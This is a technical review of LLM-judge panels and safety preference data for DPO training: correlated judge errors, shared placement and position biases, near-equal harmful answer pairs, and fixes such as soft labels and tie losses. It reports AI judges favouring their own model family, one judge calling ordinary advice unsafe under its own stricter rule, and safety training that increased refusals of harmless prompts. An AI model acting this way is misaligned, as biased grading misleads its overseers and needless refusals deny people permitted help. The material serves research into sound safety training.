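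Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much judges' errors overlap. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged 1,000 items from each of four datasets. Three came from ChaosNLI, where 100 people labelled each item. In two of these (MNLI and SNLI), the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third (AlphaNLI), it is to pick the more plausible of two explanations. The fourth dataset was RewardBench, whose pairs have a known better answer.

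For every item, a judge scored 1 if it made an error and 0 if it didn't. On the ChaosNLI items, an error meant disagreeing with the label that most people chose. Kohli calculated the correlation between the scores of each pair of judges and averaged the 36 results to get φ. A formula from survey statistics then converts k judges into a number of effective votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

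Nine judges count as nine votes if their errors are uncorrelated, but as only one if their errors always coincide. On MNLI, the correlation between errors (φ) was 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. Three judges provided 1.69, and with this correlation no number of judges could provide more than 2.56. On the other datasets, nine judges provided between 1.99 and 2.48.

| Dataset | Best single judge | Majority of nine | Predicted for independent judges |
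|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

The nine judges together were no more accurate than the best single judge, although a developer would need labelled data to identify that judge. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy barely helped.

Split votes still helped identify likely errors. On MNLI, the majority was wrong on 36.9% of the items where the judges disagreed and 9.1% of those where they were unanimous. But if the judges had made errors independently, only about 0.02% of the unanimous verdicts would have been wrong.

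Adding many more judges doesn't solve the problem. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, repeated the calculation with 32 judges and got 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes on the ChaosNLI tasks. On 1,000 online comments that people had rated for toxicity, a different panel of 32 judges provided only 1.68 effective votes.

None of these studies measured near-equal pairs, which have no correct answer and so no errors to correlate. As a rough guide, suppose judges' verdicts on such pairs were as correlated as their errors on RewardBench (φ = 0.44), and each judge picked answer A half the time. Two judges would then agree on (1 + 0.44)/2 = 72% of the pairs, and three would be unanimous on 58%. The 70% in the earlier example is therefore plausible.

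### Judges that disagree but share a bias

Judges with low agreement can still share preferences. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on pairs of answers with nearly identical content. Both answers in a pair contained the same text and an advertisement for the same product, but the advertisement appeared in a different place. The judges compared the answers on six questions, such as which read more smoothly and which was better overall, and could call a tie.

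Two judges gave the same verdict about 65% of the time when the advertisement had a "Sponsored" label and 63% when it didn't. Corrected for chance, their agreement was only 0.40 and 0.38 out of 1. Swapping the order of the two answers also changed 21% to 47% of a judge's verdicts, depending on the judge and the label.

Seven of the eight judges preferred the advertisement at the end of the answer, with or without the label. People also preferred labelled advertisements there, but they preferred unlabelled ones late in the text, before the end. A majority vote can't correct a preference that most of the judges share. The majority vote matched people's replies 47.9% of the time with the label and 50.4% without it, almost the same as the best single judge (48.1% and 50.3%).

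These pairs look nearly equal because the answers differ so little, but many people had a preference about placement, so some of the disagreement was about real differences.

### Disagreement about what counts as safe

Judges may also split because they apply different standards. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, six judges answered yes-or-no questions about single answers, such as whether the answer was safe, refused the request or included warnings. Some prompts concerned violence, crime and similar topics, while others concerned advice or automated decisions in fields such as finance.

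| Question and topic (English) | Judges gave the same reply | Agreement corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| Did it refuse? Violence and crime | 95% | 0.90 |
| Is it safe? Violence and crime | 92% | 0.60 |
| Is it safe? Advice and decisions | 74% | −0.04 |

Most judges called almost every advice answer safe, so the 74% agreement in the last row is not high. Two judges that said "safe" at random 90% of the time would agree on 82% of answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of these answers unsafe, explaining that a model shouldn't give such advice at all. Its dissent reflects a stricter policy and doesn't suggest that the answers were hard to judge.

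Judges agreed more on violence and crime, but the model that wrote the answers mostly refused those prompts, and it is much easier to agree that a refusal is safe than to rank two answers that comply. Specialized safety classifiers also differ by topic. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), ShieldGemma flagged far fewer answers about cyberattacks and financial crime than two other classifiers, but more about chemical weapons. A panel that includes ShieldGemma could easily split on whether a phishing guide is unsafe, even if the guide's content is clear.

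### What a split vote can mean

A split vote has at least four possible explanations, and the votes alone don't distinguish them.

| Explanation | What a developer would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Near-equal pair | People mostly call a tie, and the judges' verdicts often change with the order or on repeated runs |
| Contested pair | People have firm but opposite preferences |
| Vague rubric | The votes change when the instructions explain how to weigh one kind of harm against another |
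| One weak judge | The same judge dissents on many pairs, including planted pairs with a clear winner |

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues found that 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2 were contested, meaning that people disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. In the samples the researchers read, length was the most frequent cause of disagreement, but 20% of the disagreements in MultiPref involved two different styles of refusal and 5% involved one answer that refused and one that complied. They concluded that most disagreements came from differences in taste or from unclear prompts, and so should not be treated as random errors.

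A panel can also miss a contested pair because its judges all agree. When people disagreed about whether a model should have complied with a request from Anthropic's harmlessness data, the judge Zhang and colleagues tested preferred the compliant answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. If the other judges on a panel share this preference, they will all vote for compliance.

There is evidence that models often disagree about the same material that people do. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models with human annotators on text-labelling tasks. In the more reliable studies, the models' agreement with a person fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on ambiguous ones. This supports using splits between judges to find difficult pairs, but an ambiguous text could correspond to either a near-equal pair or a contested one.

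Rewriting the rubric is a reasonable test for vagueness, because wording has a large effect. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) changed only the judge's prompt, and the share of answers it labeled harmful moved by up to 24 percentage points. But a rewrite that produces more agreement hasn't necessarily improved the labels, because a clearer rubric can make every judge break a tie in the same arbitrary way. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) had a model clarify the rubrics for a panel of five judges. The judges then agreed more with each other, but their agreement with people did not increase.

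The effect of a weak judge is easy to calculate. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, add a sensitivity γ for each judge to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(judge picks A) = 1 / (1 + e^−γ(s_A − s_B))

For a clear pair with a gap of 3, a judge with γ = 1 picks the better answer 95% of the time, but a judge with γ = 0.1 does so only 57% of the time. If their votes are independent, three judges with γ = 1 split on 14% of such pairs. Replacing one of them with a judge with γ = 0.1 raises the split rate to 48%, although the answers haven't changed.

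Their method estimates γ from the judges' verdicts, without human labels. This helps find a judge that guesses, but it can mislead if most judges share a bias. In the test with added apologies, for example, a method that relies on agreement could have given the least weight to Command R Plus, the judge that was right.

### Choosing the panel

Choosing judges from different companies does little to make their errors independent. In Kohli's study, the average error correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same company and 0.39 for two from different companies. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the lowest was 0.16, between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout. Taking only the most accurate model from each of the seven families reduced the number of effective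 votes to 1.93.

A developer should therefore measure the overlap on labelled pairs, and can use the human-labelled both-unsafe pairs already needed for abstention. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate of their 32 judges and replaced at most two with less accurate but less similar ones. In all eight tests, some replacement raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and made the panel's errors more varied. They chose these panels using the same items on which they measured the gains, so the gains on new data could be smaller.

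In *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) choose judges on one part of a labelled set and test the panel on another. They add a judge only if it improves the current panel's predictions, and they may call some judges only for certain kinds of item. On JailbreakBench, a safety dataset, the chosen panel was right 85.3% of the time with an average of 2.3 calls per item, compared with 84.1% for a panel that always used all seven judges. On a set of Chatbot Arena votes, the procedure kept only one judge because adding others didn't help.

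The developer should also check which models wrote the answers. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found that judges from four model families favoured answers from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. This bias should mostly cancel out when both answers come from the same model. If the answers come from different families, it is better to leave out judges from either family.

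Each judge should see the answers in its own random order, because judges often favour the same position. The dataset should record that order. All nine of Kohli's judges leaned towards the first answer on RewardBench, and six of the eight in LLMAdBench leaned towards the second when choosing the better answer overall. Suppose two judges each independently pick the second answer in 80% of near-equal pairs. If both see the same order, they agree on 68% of these pairs for no reason related to the answers. With independent random orders, they agree on 50%. A swap test for each judge is better, but it doubles the number of calls.

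### Sending split votes to people

People who review split votes shouldn't see how the judges voted. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) hid the judges' verdicts and the existing labels from its annotator and randomized the order of the answers. A language model provided the second opinion, and the paper warns that such a model may share the judges' weaknesses. For near-equal pairs, where a shared preference for a certain tone could decide the verdict, the second opinion should come from another person.

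At least three people should review each pair, and they should be able to call a tie and say how strong their preference is. If most of them call a tie, the pair is probably near-equal. Firm preferences in opposite directions suggest a contested pair. If the reviewers agree on a winner, the LLM judges missed a real difference, and the developer can use the human label.

Reviewing every split could be expensive. If three judges guessed independently on the 3,500 both-unsafe pairs, they would split on 2,625 of them, and three reviews of each would take 7,875 human judgments. A random sample of 200 splits is enough to estimate how common each explanation is. The developer should also have people review a random sample of unanimous pairs, whose labels would otherwise go straight into training. If people called a tie on 60 out of 200 unanimous pairs, roughly 24% to 36% of all unanimous labels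 would be for near-equal pairs, and the judges would be too similar to filter them out.

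## What near-random labels do to the model trained on them

Near-equal pairs that no filter removes go into training like any other pair. A stored label doesn't include how much the two answers differ in quality, so the usual training methods treat a guess between two phishing guides the same as a clear choice between a phishing guide and a refusal.

### The DPO loss on a near-equal pair

DPO compares the model in training, π, with a frozen copy of its starting point, π_ref. For a prompt with chosen answer y⁺ and rejected answer y⁻, it calculates a margin

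m = β × [log(π(y⁺) / π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻) / π_ref(y⁻))]

and adjusts the model to reduce the loss

loss = log(1 + e^−m)

The margin starts at zero because the two models start out identical, and it grows as the chosen answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. The constant β, which Kumar et al. and Chehbouni et al. both set to 0.1, sets the margin's scale. It is unrelated to the β for position bias in earlier sections.

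Suppose the two phishing answers are equally harmful and the stored label favours B. The table shows the loss on that label, the loss on the opposite label, and their average.

| Margin in favour of B | Loss if the label is B | Loss if the label is A | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 1.313 | 0.813 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 2.127 | 1.127 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 4.018 | 2.018 |

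If the dataset contained both labels equally often, the loss would be lowest at a margin of zero, where it equals ln 2, and the model would learn no preference. If 21 of 40 labels favoured B, the loss would be lowest at a margin of ln(21/19) ≈ 0.1, and the model would learn a slight preference for B that matches the labels.

But most datasets have one label per pair, and the loss on that label keeps falling as the margin grows. Training can therefore keep strengthening a preference that began as the judge's guess.

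Only small changes to the model are needed to do this. With β = 0.1, a margin of 4 requires the log-probabilities of the two answers to move apart by 40. If each answer is 200 tokens (word pieces) long, it is enough to make each token of the chosen answer about 10% more likely and each token of the rejected answer about 10% less likely. Repetition also helps. Kumar and colleagues made five passes over their data, so each label pushed their models in the same direction five times. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, report severe overfitting in safety training, although they attribute it to how well the model understands each answer rather than to wrong labels.

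A model can learn which answer a label prefers without changing what it writes. Menezes and colleagues trained a small Portuguese model on pairs that each contained a good refusal and a harmful answer the model had written. Training accuracy reached about 100%, but the answers the model generated did not change, even on the training prompts. The researchers attribute this to the small dataset and the model's strong tendency to comply. If clear, correct labels can have so little effect, a few near-random labels that a model has memorized may also do little. The larger risks come from patterns that many labels share and from side effects on other answers.

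### When random labels cancel out

Coin-flip errors tend to cancel in a reward model, but a judge's bias toward politeness does not. If the model is trained with coin-flip labels on n near-equal pairs in which one answer is politer than the other, its estimate of the effect of politeness will be close to zero, with a standard error of about 2/√n in log-odds. The standard error is 0.2 for 100 pairs and 0.03 for 3,500.

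If the judge instead picks the polite answer in 73% of these pairs, the reward model will score polite answers about ln(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1 point higher, and the chat model trained on its scores will learn to be polite.

DPO also trains a single network on all the pairs, so random labels partly cancel. A large reward model can memorize individual pairs, but it then scores new answers, where a memorized preference between two specific texts rarely matters. DPO directly changes the probabilities of the answers in each pair, which also changes the probabilities of other answers to the same prompt.

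*SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence that systematic label errors damage reward models more than random ones do. The researchers trained small reward models on about 102,000 safety pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and another dataset. Reversing up to 5% of the labels at random changed the models' scores on a safety benchmark by less than 1 point, although at 5% it lowered scores on ordinary chat by about 5 points. Reversing 5% systematically lowered the safety scores by about 20 points. Those systematic reversals were deliberately designed to undermine safety, so a judge's bias toward polite answers would probably do much less harm.

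### How much label noise DPO tolerates

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured the effect of wrong labels on DPO. They sampled pairs of answers from a small model and labelled them with a much larger reward model, whose labels they treated as correct. They then made between 5% and 50% of the labels wrong, trained the small model on the result, and counted how often its answers beat the original model's. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts and giving helpful replies.

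Up to 30% noise, each additional 10 percentage points of wrong labels lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45% noise, but at 50%, where the labels carry no information, the trained model lost to the model it started from more often than it won.

These results allow a rough estimate for safety data. In the running example, 3,500 of the 10,000 pairs are both-unsafe. If all of their labels were coin flips and 10% of the other labels were wrong, the overall noise rate would be 24%, within the range where DPO loses little. If 82% of the pairs were both-unsafe, as in the half of PKU-SafeRLHF that Kumar and colleagues audited, the rate would be 43%, where performance drops steeply. Both figures are pessimistic because many both-unsafe pairs differ in ways a judge can detect.

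Errors on near-equal pairs may still harm the trained model, even though the wrong answer in such a pair is almost as good as the right one. Gao and colleagues tested something close to this with three kinds of label noise. One kind reversed labels uniformly, and another concentrated the errors on pairs with a small quality gap. At the same overall error rate, they found no significant difference in the damage. This doesn't prove that the errors on close pairs were responsible, but it is a reason not to dismiss them.

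In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026), whose method learns a shared safety standard from many people's choices, randomly reversing labels steadily weakened safety but left task performance largely intact. *SAFER* found roughly the opposite, with random errors hurting chat more than safety. The methods are very different, so neither result shows which ability generally fails first.

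### Adding ties to the training data

Reversed labels are only a stand-in for near-equal pairs. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, added near-equal pairs directly by replacing up to 30% of the pairs in UltraFeedback, a dataset of general chat answers, with pairs whose two answers had received the same score. They then trained models with plain DPO, RE-PO and their own method, PLC-DPO. RE-PO treats a label as either correct or reversed. PLC-DPO also allows for a tie, for which it uses a loss that is lowest at a margin of zero.

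The scores are average win rates on three chat benchmarks against a model trained with plain DPO on the same data. A reward model judges the comparisons. Plain DPO scores 50 by definition.

| Share of equal-score pairs | Plain DPO | RE-PO | PLC-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 46.8 | 58.3 |
| 10% | 50 | 44.9 | 59.7 |
| 20% | 50 | 51.3 | 64.4 |
| 30% | 50 | 51.6 | 68.5 |

As ties were added, PLC-DPO's lead over plain DPO grew from 8.3 to 18.5 points. The most natural explanation is that the ties harmed plain DPO more than PLC-DPO. But the test has no fixed opponent, so it doesn't show how much worse plain DPO became, or whether PLC-DPO also got worse.

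Some of the movement is also noise. Cho and colleagues retrained plain DPO with three random seeds and compared the results with one fixed run of the same method. The average win rates on the same three benchmarks were between 41% and 48%, so a change of a point or two in the table means little.

It is also unclear how much the loss for ties contributed. In a test on a smaller model, with no ties added to the data, removing this loss lowered the average win rate only from 59.0% to 57.6%, while removing the option to treat a label as reversed lowered it to 51.6%. The loss for ties might matter more when the data contains many ties.

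### When a correct label favours a harmful answer

Better labels don't solve every problem with pairs in which both answers are unsafe. If careful annotators correctly judge one phishing guide to be slightly less harmful than another, the chosen answer is still a phishing guide.

The effect of near-random labels on the model depends on the training method. Many developers first fine-tune the model to imitate the chosen answers, using the loss −log π(y⁺), and then apply DPO. Chehbouni and colleagues did this in their experiments, with one pass of imitation followed by two of DPO. The imitation loss does not depend on the rejected answer and falls only when the chosen answer becomes more likely, so the model learns to write phishing guide B, or guide A if the label is swapped. Chehbouni and colleagues' audit of the harmless split of HH-RLHF found that 43.7% of the preferred conversations were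 harmful, and all of these would become examples to imitate.

Even so, the acceptable examples may outweigh the harmful ones. *Safer-Instruct* (2023) reports that fine-tuning alone on HH-RLHF made its models considerably more harmless overall. The models could still have given worse answers to the prompts whose chosen answers were harmful, since an average would not show this.

DPO is less direct, because its loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two answers change relative to each other. Suppose training makes guide B eight times as likely as before and guide A twice as likely. The ratio of B's probability to A's has grown by a factor of 4, so with β = 0.1 the margin is 0.1 × ln 4 ≈ 0.14 and the loss is 0.63. If training instead makes B half as likely and A one-eighth as likely, the ratio grows by the same factor and the loss is the same, even though the model has become less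 likely to produce either guide.

Pairwise labels also leave the absolute level of a reward model's scores undetermined. Adding a constant to every score leaves all the Bradley-Terry probabilities unchanged, so scores of 5 and 4 fit the label on the phishing pair exactly as well as −5 and −6. Whether the guides rank below a refusal depends on other pairs, mainly mixed ones. With enough mixed pairs, a correct label on two harmful answers could be useful, because it would push a model that still complies towards the less harmful answer.

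Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue in *BSO* against using pairs of harmful answers at all. An ideally safe model would give both answers a probability close to zero, so they expect no useful training signal from ranking one above the other. This is convincing as a description of the finished model, but a model that complies with most harmful requests is far from that point, and the order of its harmful answers might matter during training. Nguyen and colleagues drop these pairs from their data, but their reported tests vary other settings, so they don't measure the effect of dropping them.

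### Where the lost probability goes

DPO often makes both the chosen and rejected answers less likely while widening the gap between them. The probability they lose moves to other answers, and the DPO loss doesn't control which ones. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They prove, for a simplified model, that the chosen answer tends to lose more probability when the model's internal representations of the two answers are similar.

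The paper's simplest experiment trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When "No" was the chosen answer and "Never" the rejected one, the probability of "No" in the small model OLMo-1B fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes". Pushing down "Never" also pushed down "No" because the two words are so similar, and "Yes" gained because the direction that separates them happened to point towards the opposite meaning.

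They then tried to make two chat models refuse more often. For each unsafe prompt, they sampled two answers from the model. If only one was a refusal, they preferred it, and otherwise they let a reward model choose. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. The table shows how often the models refused the training prompts.

| Model | Refusals before DPO | Refusals after DPO |
|---|---|---|
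| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

The drop on held-out prompts was similar. No label ranked a non-refusal above a refusal, but the models still became much more willing to comply.

Two further results are relevant to both-unsafe pairs. Choosing the winner at random between two answers of the same type gave similar results, so the damage didn't depend on the reward model's choices, and a more accurate judge might not have prevented it. Razin and colleagues also trained separately on pairs of two refusals and pairs of two non-refusals, and refusal rates fell in both cases.

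The result for non-refusals is the closest available evidence on both-unsafe pairs. The models refused less, even though lowering the probability of two compliant answers could have left more for refusals. The lost probability presumably went to other compliant answers, although Razin and colleagues say it is generally hard to predict which answers will gain.

Razin and colleagues also trained the model on only the 5% of pairs whose answers it represented least similarly, most of which contained one refusal and one non-refusal. This prevented the drop in refusal rates. Adding an imitation term to the DPO loss also prevented it, but raised refusal rates less. The imitation term keeps the chosen answer likely, which makes sense when both answers are refusals but would keep a phishing guide likely when both are phishing guides.

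### What these experiments leave open for both-unsafe pairs

The experiments on noise used artificial errors. Gao and colleagues reversed labels without regard to tone or formatting, which often influence a real judge's errors, so their curve probably understates the damage from a judge with strong stylistic preferences. Their data also contained no harmful requests, and the equal-score pairs in *PLC-DPO* came from general chat. Those pairs show that ties can matter in training, but when two good answers tie, the "chosen" answer is still good.

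Razin and colleagues used unsafe prompts, but their two models already refused most of them. The effect might differ for a model that complies with nearly everything, because it has few refusals to lose. Both models were also small and date from 2024.

The studies that remove both-unsafe pairs don't show how those pairs affect the trained model either. Kumar and colleagues trained all their models on the filtered data, so they have no model trained on the pairs they removed. *Suan* compares plain DPO with SafeDPO, which discards both-unsafe pairs, and finds that both methods make models much more harmless but also lead to more unnecessary refusals and lower-quality answers. With both methods, the chosen answers became less likely during training. But SafeDPO also changes the loss, and *Suan* builds its training pairs from the dataset's safety flags, so the data for plain DPO may have included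 few both-unsafe pairs.

None of these studies trains otherwise identical models with and without both-unsafe pairs. A developer could do so with three versions of one dataset: one with only mixed pairs, one that adds both-unsafe pairs with the judge's labels, and one that adds the same pairs with random labels. All three models should start from the same checkpoint and take the same number of training steps on mixed pairs, with several random seeds for each version. Comparing the first and third models would show the effect of including both-unsafe pairs at all, and comparing the second and third would show whether the judge's labels helped or hurt. The developer should measure both how often each model complies with harmful requests and how harmful its compliant answers are, because labels on both-unsafe pairs could make those answers less harmful without making them less frequent.

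## Choosing whether to drop, soften, relabel or replace the flagged pairs

After an audit finds the near-equal and both-unsafe pairs, the developer can drop them, soften their labels, train on them as ties, have people relabel them, or add a safe answer to each prompt. The best choice depends on what the data will be used to train. A reward model that grades harm might need to learn which of two phishing guides is worse, but a chat model has little need to, because it should write neither.

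### Dropping pairs that have no safe answer

*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) edits the dataset before training, using a safety flag for each answer. It keeps a pair if the chosen answer is safe, swaps the labels if only the rejected answer is safe, and discards the pair if both answers are unsafe. *BSO* (Nguyen and colleagues) uses the same rules.

Both papers start from labels that record which answer is more helpful, and this matters for the argument. *BSO* subtracts a penalty C from the helpfulness score r of every unsafe answer. In a mixed pair, a large enough C always puts the safe answer ahead. In a both-unsafe pair, the penalties cancel:

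(r_A − C) − (r_B − C) = r_A − r_B

When two answers are equally harmful, only the difference in helpfulness remains, so training on the pair would teach the model to prefer the more useful of two phishing guides. That is a good reason to drop the pair. Datasets labelled for harmlessness don't have this problem, so the case for dropping pairs from them rests on the previous section's argument that ranking two answers a safe model would almost never give adds no useful signal.

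Kim and colleagues trained several versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on about 27,000 pairs with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. The four versions below all add the same term to the loss, which pushes safe and unsafe answers further apart. On the helpfulness scale, the starting model scores 0 and a model trained with plain DPO on the helpfulness labels scores 10.

| Training data | Both-unsafe pairs | Harmless answers | Helpfulness |
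|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs, helpfulness labels | Kept | 51.6% | 9.18 |
| Only pairs with a safe chosen answer, helpfulness labels | Dropped | 62.1% | 8.82 |
| All pairs, harmlessness labels | Kept | 93.9% | 3.43 |
| SafeDPO | Dropped | 97.2% | 4.86 |

The methods in the second and fourth rows both drop pairs in which both answers are unsafe, but SafeDPO swaps the reversed pairs, while the simpler filter discards them. The swapped pairs seem to account for most of SafeDPO's advantage, so a developer who only deletes bad pairs can lose a lot of useful data.

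The third and fourth rows are the closest test of dropping both-unsafe pairs. A model trained on harmlessness labels for every pair, including the both-unsafe ones, was only 3.3 points less harmless than SafeDPO. That difference may have another cause, because the two versions also use different labels for pairs of safe answers. On this evidence, correct labels on both-unsafe pairs seem neither very damaging nor necessary.

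SafeDPO also made the model more cautious. It fully or partly refused 12.4% of 250 harmless prompts, some of which sound dangerous (such as how to kill someone in a video game). The rate was 4% for DPO on harmlessness labels and 0.4% for the simple filter, both without the extra term. Nguyen and colleagues suggest in *BSO* that pairs of two safe answers help preserve helpfulness, which is a reason to keep them when dropping pairs of two unsafe answers.

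A developer with risk scores instead of flags can use two thresholds. Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, train a small add-on that makes a released model behave more like a safer one. They keep a pair only if the two risk scores differ by more than a minimum margin and the chosen answer's own score is below a maximum. Here is how the rule would work with invented scores from 0 to 1, a minimum margin of 0.3 and a maximum risk of 0.2:

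| Chosen and rejected answers | Risk scores | Margin large enough? | Chosen answer acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal and phishing guide | 0.05 and 0.90 | Yes | Yes |
| Misleading protest plan and armed overthrow | 0.60 and 0.95 | Yes | No |
| Two phishing guides | 0.88 and 0.90 | No | No |
| Two similar answers near the safety line | 0.18 and 0.25 | No | Yes |

Only the first pair passes both tests. Requiring only a margin would keep the protest plan as a "chosen" answer, and limiting only the risk would keep the borderline pair, whose label could easily be noise.

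### Softening the label

A soft label replaces "A is better" with a probability p that A is better. If m is the margin in favour of A (the difference in scores for a reward model, or the DPO margin from the previous section), the cross-entropy loss is

loss = p × log(1 + e^−m) + (1 − p) × log(1 + e^m)

When p = 1, this is the ordinary loss, which keeps falling as the margin grows. When p is between 0 and 1, the loss is lowest at m = ln(p / (1 − p)).

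In the earlier GPT-4o-mini example, the slightly better answer won 52% of the time over both orders. With a soft label of p = 0.52, the loss is lowest at a margin of ln(0.52/0.48) ≈ 0.08. A margin of 4 would give a loss of 1.94, so the soft label penalizes turning a slight preference into a strong one. With a hard label for the same answer, the loss at that margin would be only 0.02.

Anthropic used soft labels for Constitutional AI in 2022. It rescaled the judge's probabilities for the letters A and B to add up to 1 and trained the reward model on them. This worked much better than hard labels, which the researchers attributed to the probabilities being fairly accurate.

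When the judge wrote out its reasoning first, its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%. Anthropic then clamped them by moving any value outside a fixed range to the nearest end of that range. A range of 20% to 80% helped slightly, and 40% to 60% helped more. Without clamping, the finished model gave more extreme responses.

Clamping a 99% verdict to 60% lowers the reward margin that best fits the label from 4.6 to 0.4, which limits the damage from an overconfident guess. But a confident verdict between a refusal and a phishing guide also becomes 60%, so the labels no longer distinguish justified confidence from a guess. Averaging the judge's verdicts over both answer orders and several written explanations takes more calls but can preserve that distinction.

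Softening the labels doesn't remove a judge's preference for a style, such as politeness, so the reward model still learns it. A soft label on two phishing guides also doesn't teach a chat model to refuse. Softening suits near-equal pairs of acceptable answers, where a weak preference may be worth keeping.

### Training on ties

If the judge or the reviewers declared a tie, the developer can train on that verdict directly. Chen and colleagues put the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models into DPO, using the DPO margin as the quality gap. For a pair with a winner, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the chosen answer wins. For a tied pair, it is

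loss = −log P(tie)

With the settings used earlier for the two tie models, the losses on a tied pair are close to those for a 50/50 soft label:

| Margin in either direction | 50/50 soft label | Tie, Rao-Kupper | Tie, Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 1.13 | 1.40 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 2.02 | 3.08 | 1.56 |

All three losses are lowest at zero. Rao-Kupper penalizes a large margin most heavily, and Davidson is the most lenient.

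Chen and colleagues tested this on two translation tasks and one summarization task. For translation, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them automatically. The best and worst formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to plain DPO, with the slightly higher-scoring translation as the winner, made the results worse. The DPO variants with a tie loss avoided this decline but performed only about as well as plain DPO trained on the clear pairs alone, so dropping the ties would have given similar quality with less work.

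The tie loss also kept the model closer to its starting point and made it better at recognizing ties. On new translations, the Rao-Kupper version identified 72% of tied pairs, compared with 33% for plain DPO trained only on clear pairs. But it was less accurate on clear pairs, at 75% compared with 87% for plain DPO.

A tie loss is not much help with two phishing guides, because it is lowest when the ratio between their probabilities stays where it started. If the original model was twice as likely to write guide A as guide B, the loss favours keeping it that way, regardless of how often the model writes either one.

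### Relabelling with a severity scale

Some both-unsafe pairs differ in harm in a way the judge missed or got wrong. The developer can have people relabel the pairs using a written rubric. The rubric should define several severity levels, as PKU-SafeRLHF does, and explain how to weigh usable detail against insults or a missing warning. Reviewers rate each answer separately before comparing the two, and they can call a tie. The armed overthrow and the misleading protest plan should get different levels, while the two phishing guides should get the same level and probably a tie.

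Reviewing each of the 3,500 both-unsafe pairs in the running example three times would require 10,500 judgments. At one minute each, they would take 175 hours and cost about £1,600 at the £9 an hour that Kim and colleagues paid for their human evaluation. Long answers or specialist subjects would cost much more, and the reviewers would have to read a lot of disturbing material.

People also find it hard to put a number on how much worse one answer is. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) proposes asking them the easier question of which of two preferences is stronger. For example, a reviewer can easily say that the preference for a refusal over a phishing guide is stronger than the preference for one phishing guide over another. The reward model then learns to make the gap between its scores larger for the first pair than for the second.

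This question still needs a winner in each pair, so reviewers should settle the ties first. Otherwise the method would record a guess as a weak preference.

### Adding a safe answer

Replacement avoids ranking the harmful answers. If A and B are both unsafe, the developer adds a safe answer S and builds the pairs (S, A) and (S, B), with S as the chosen answer in each. The labels are easy to get right because each pair has one safe answer and one harmful answer.

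A safe answer should exist for every prompt. SafeDPO's proofs assume this, and Kim and colleagues consider the assumption mild because a refusal is always possible. The developer can take the safe answer from a model with stronger safeguards, as Arif and colleagues do, or have the model revise its own harmful answer. In Constitutional AI, the first revision almost always removed most of the harm. Either way, someone should check the new answer against the safety policy before it goes into the "chosen" field.

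Work outside safety suggests that bad outputs can be valuable as rejected answers. Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (*DharmaOCR*, 2026) trained models to transcribe scanned pages, a task on which models sometimes repeat the same text until they hit a length limit. For each page, they collected four models' outputs and a reference transcription, then built pairs from the five, keeping repetitive outputs as rejected answers whenever possible. DPO on these pairs cut the share of repetitive outputs from 1.61% to 0.20% for one model and from 16.13% to 4.03% for another.

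If every chosen answer in the replacement pairs comes from one safer model and every rejected answer from the original model, training can reward the safer model's length, tone or formatting along with its caution. Drawing safe answers from several sources reduces this risk. Safe revisions of the original answers match their style more closely, but when the two answers in a pair are very similar, lowering the probability of the rejected one also lowers that of the chosen one, which is the problem Razin and colleagues found.

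An imitation stage before DPO should help keep the safe answers likely, and it is much less risky once none of the chosen answers is harmful. Arif and colleagues found that imitation alone gave only limited safety gains and DPO alone made the text worse, but using both gave fluent and safe answers.

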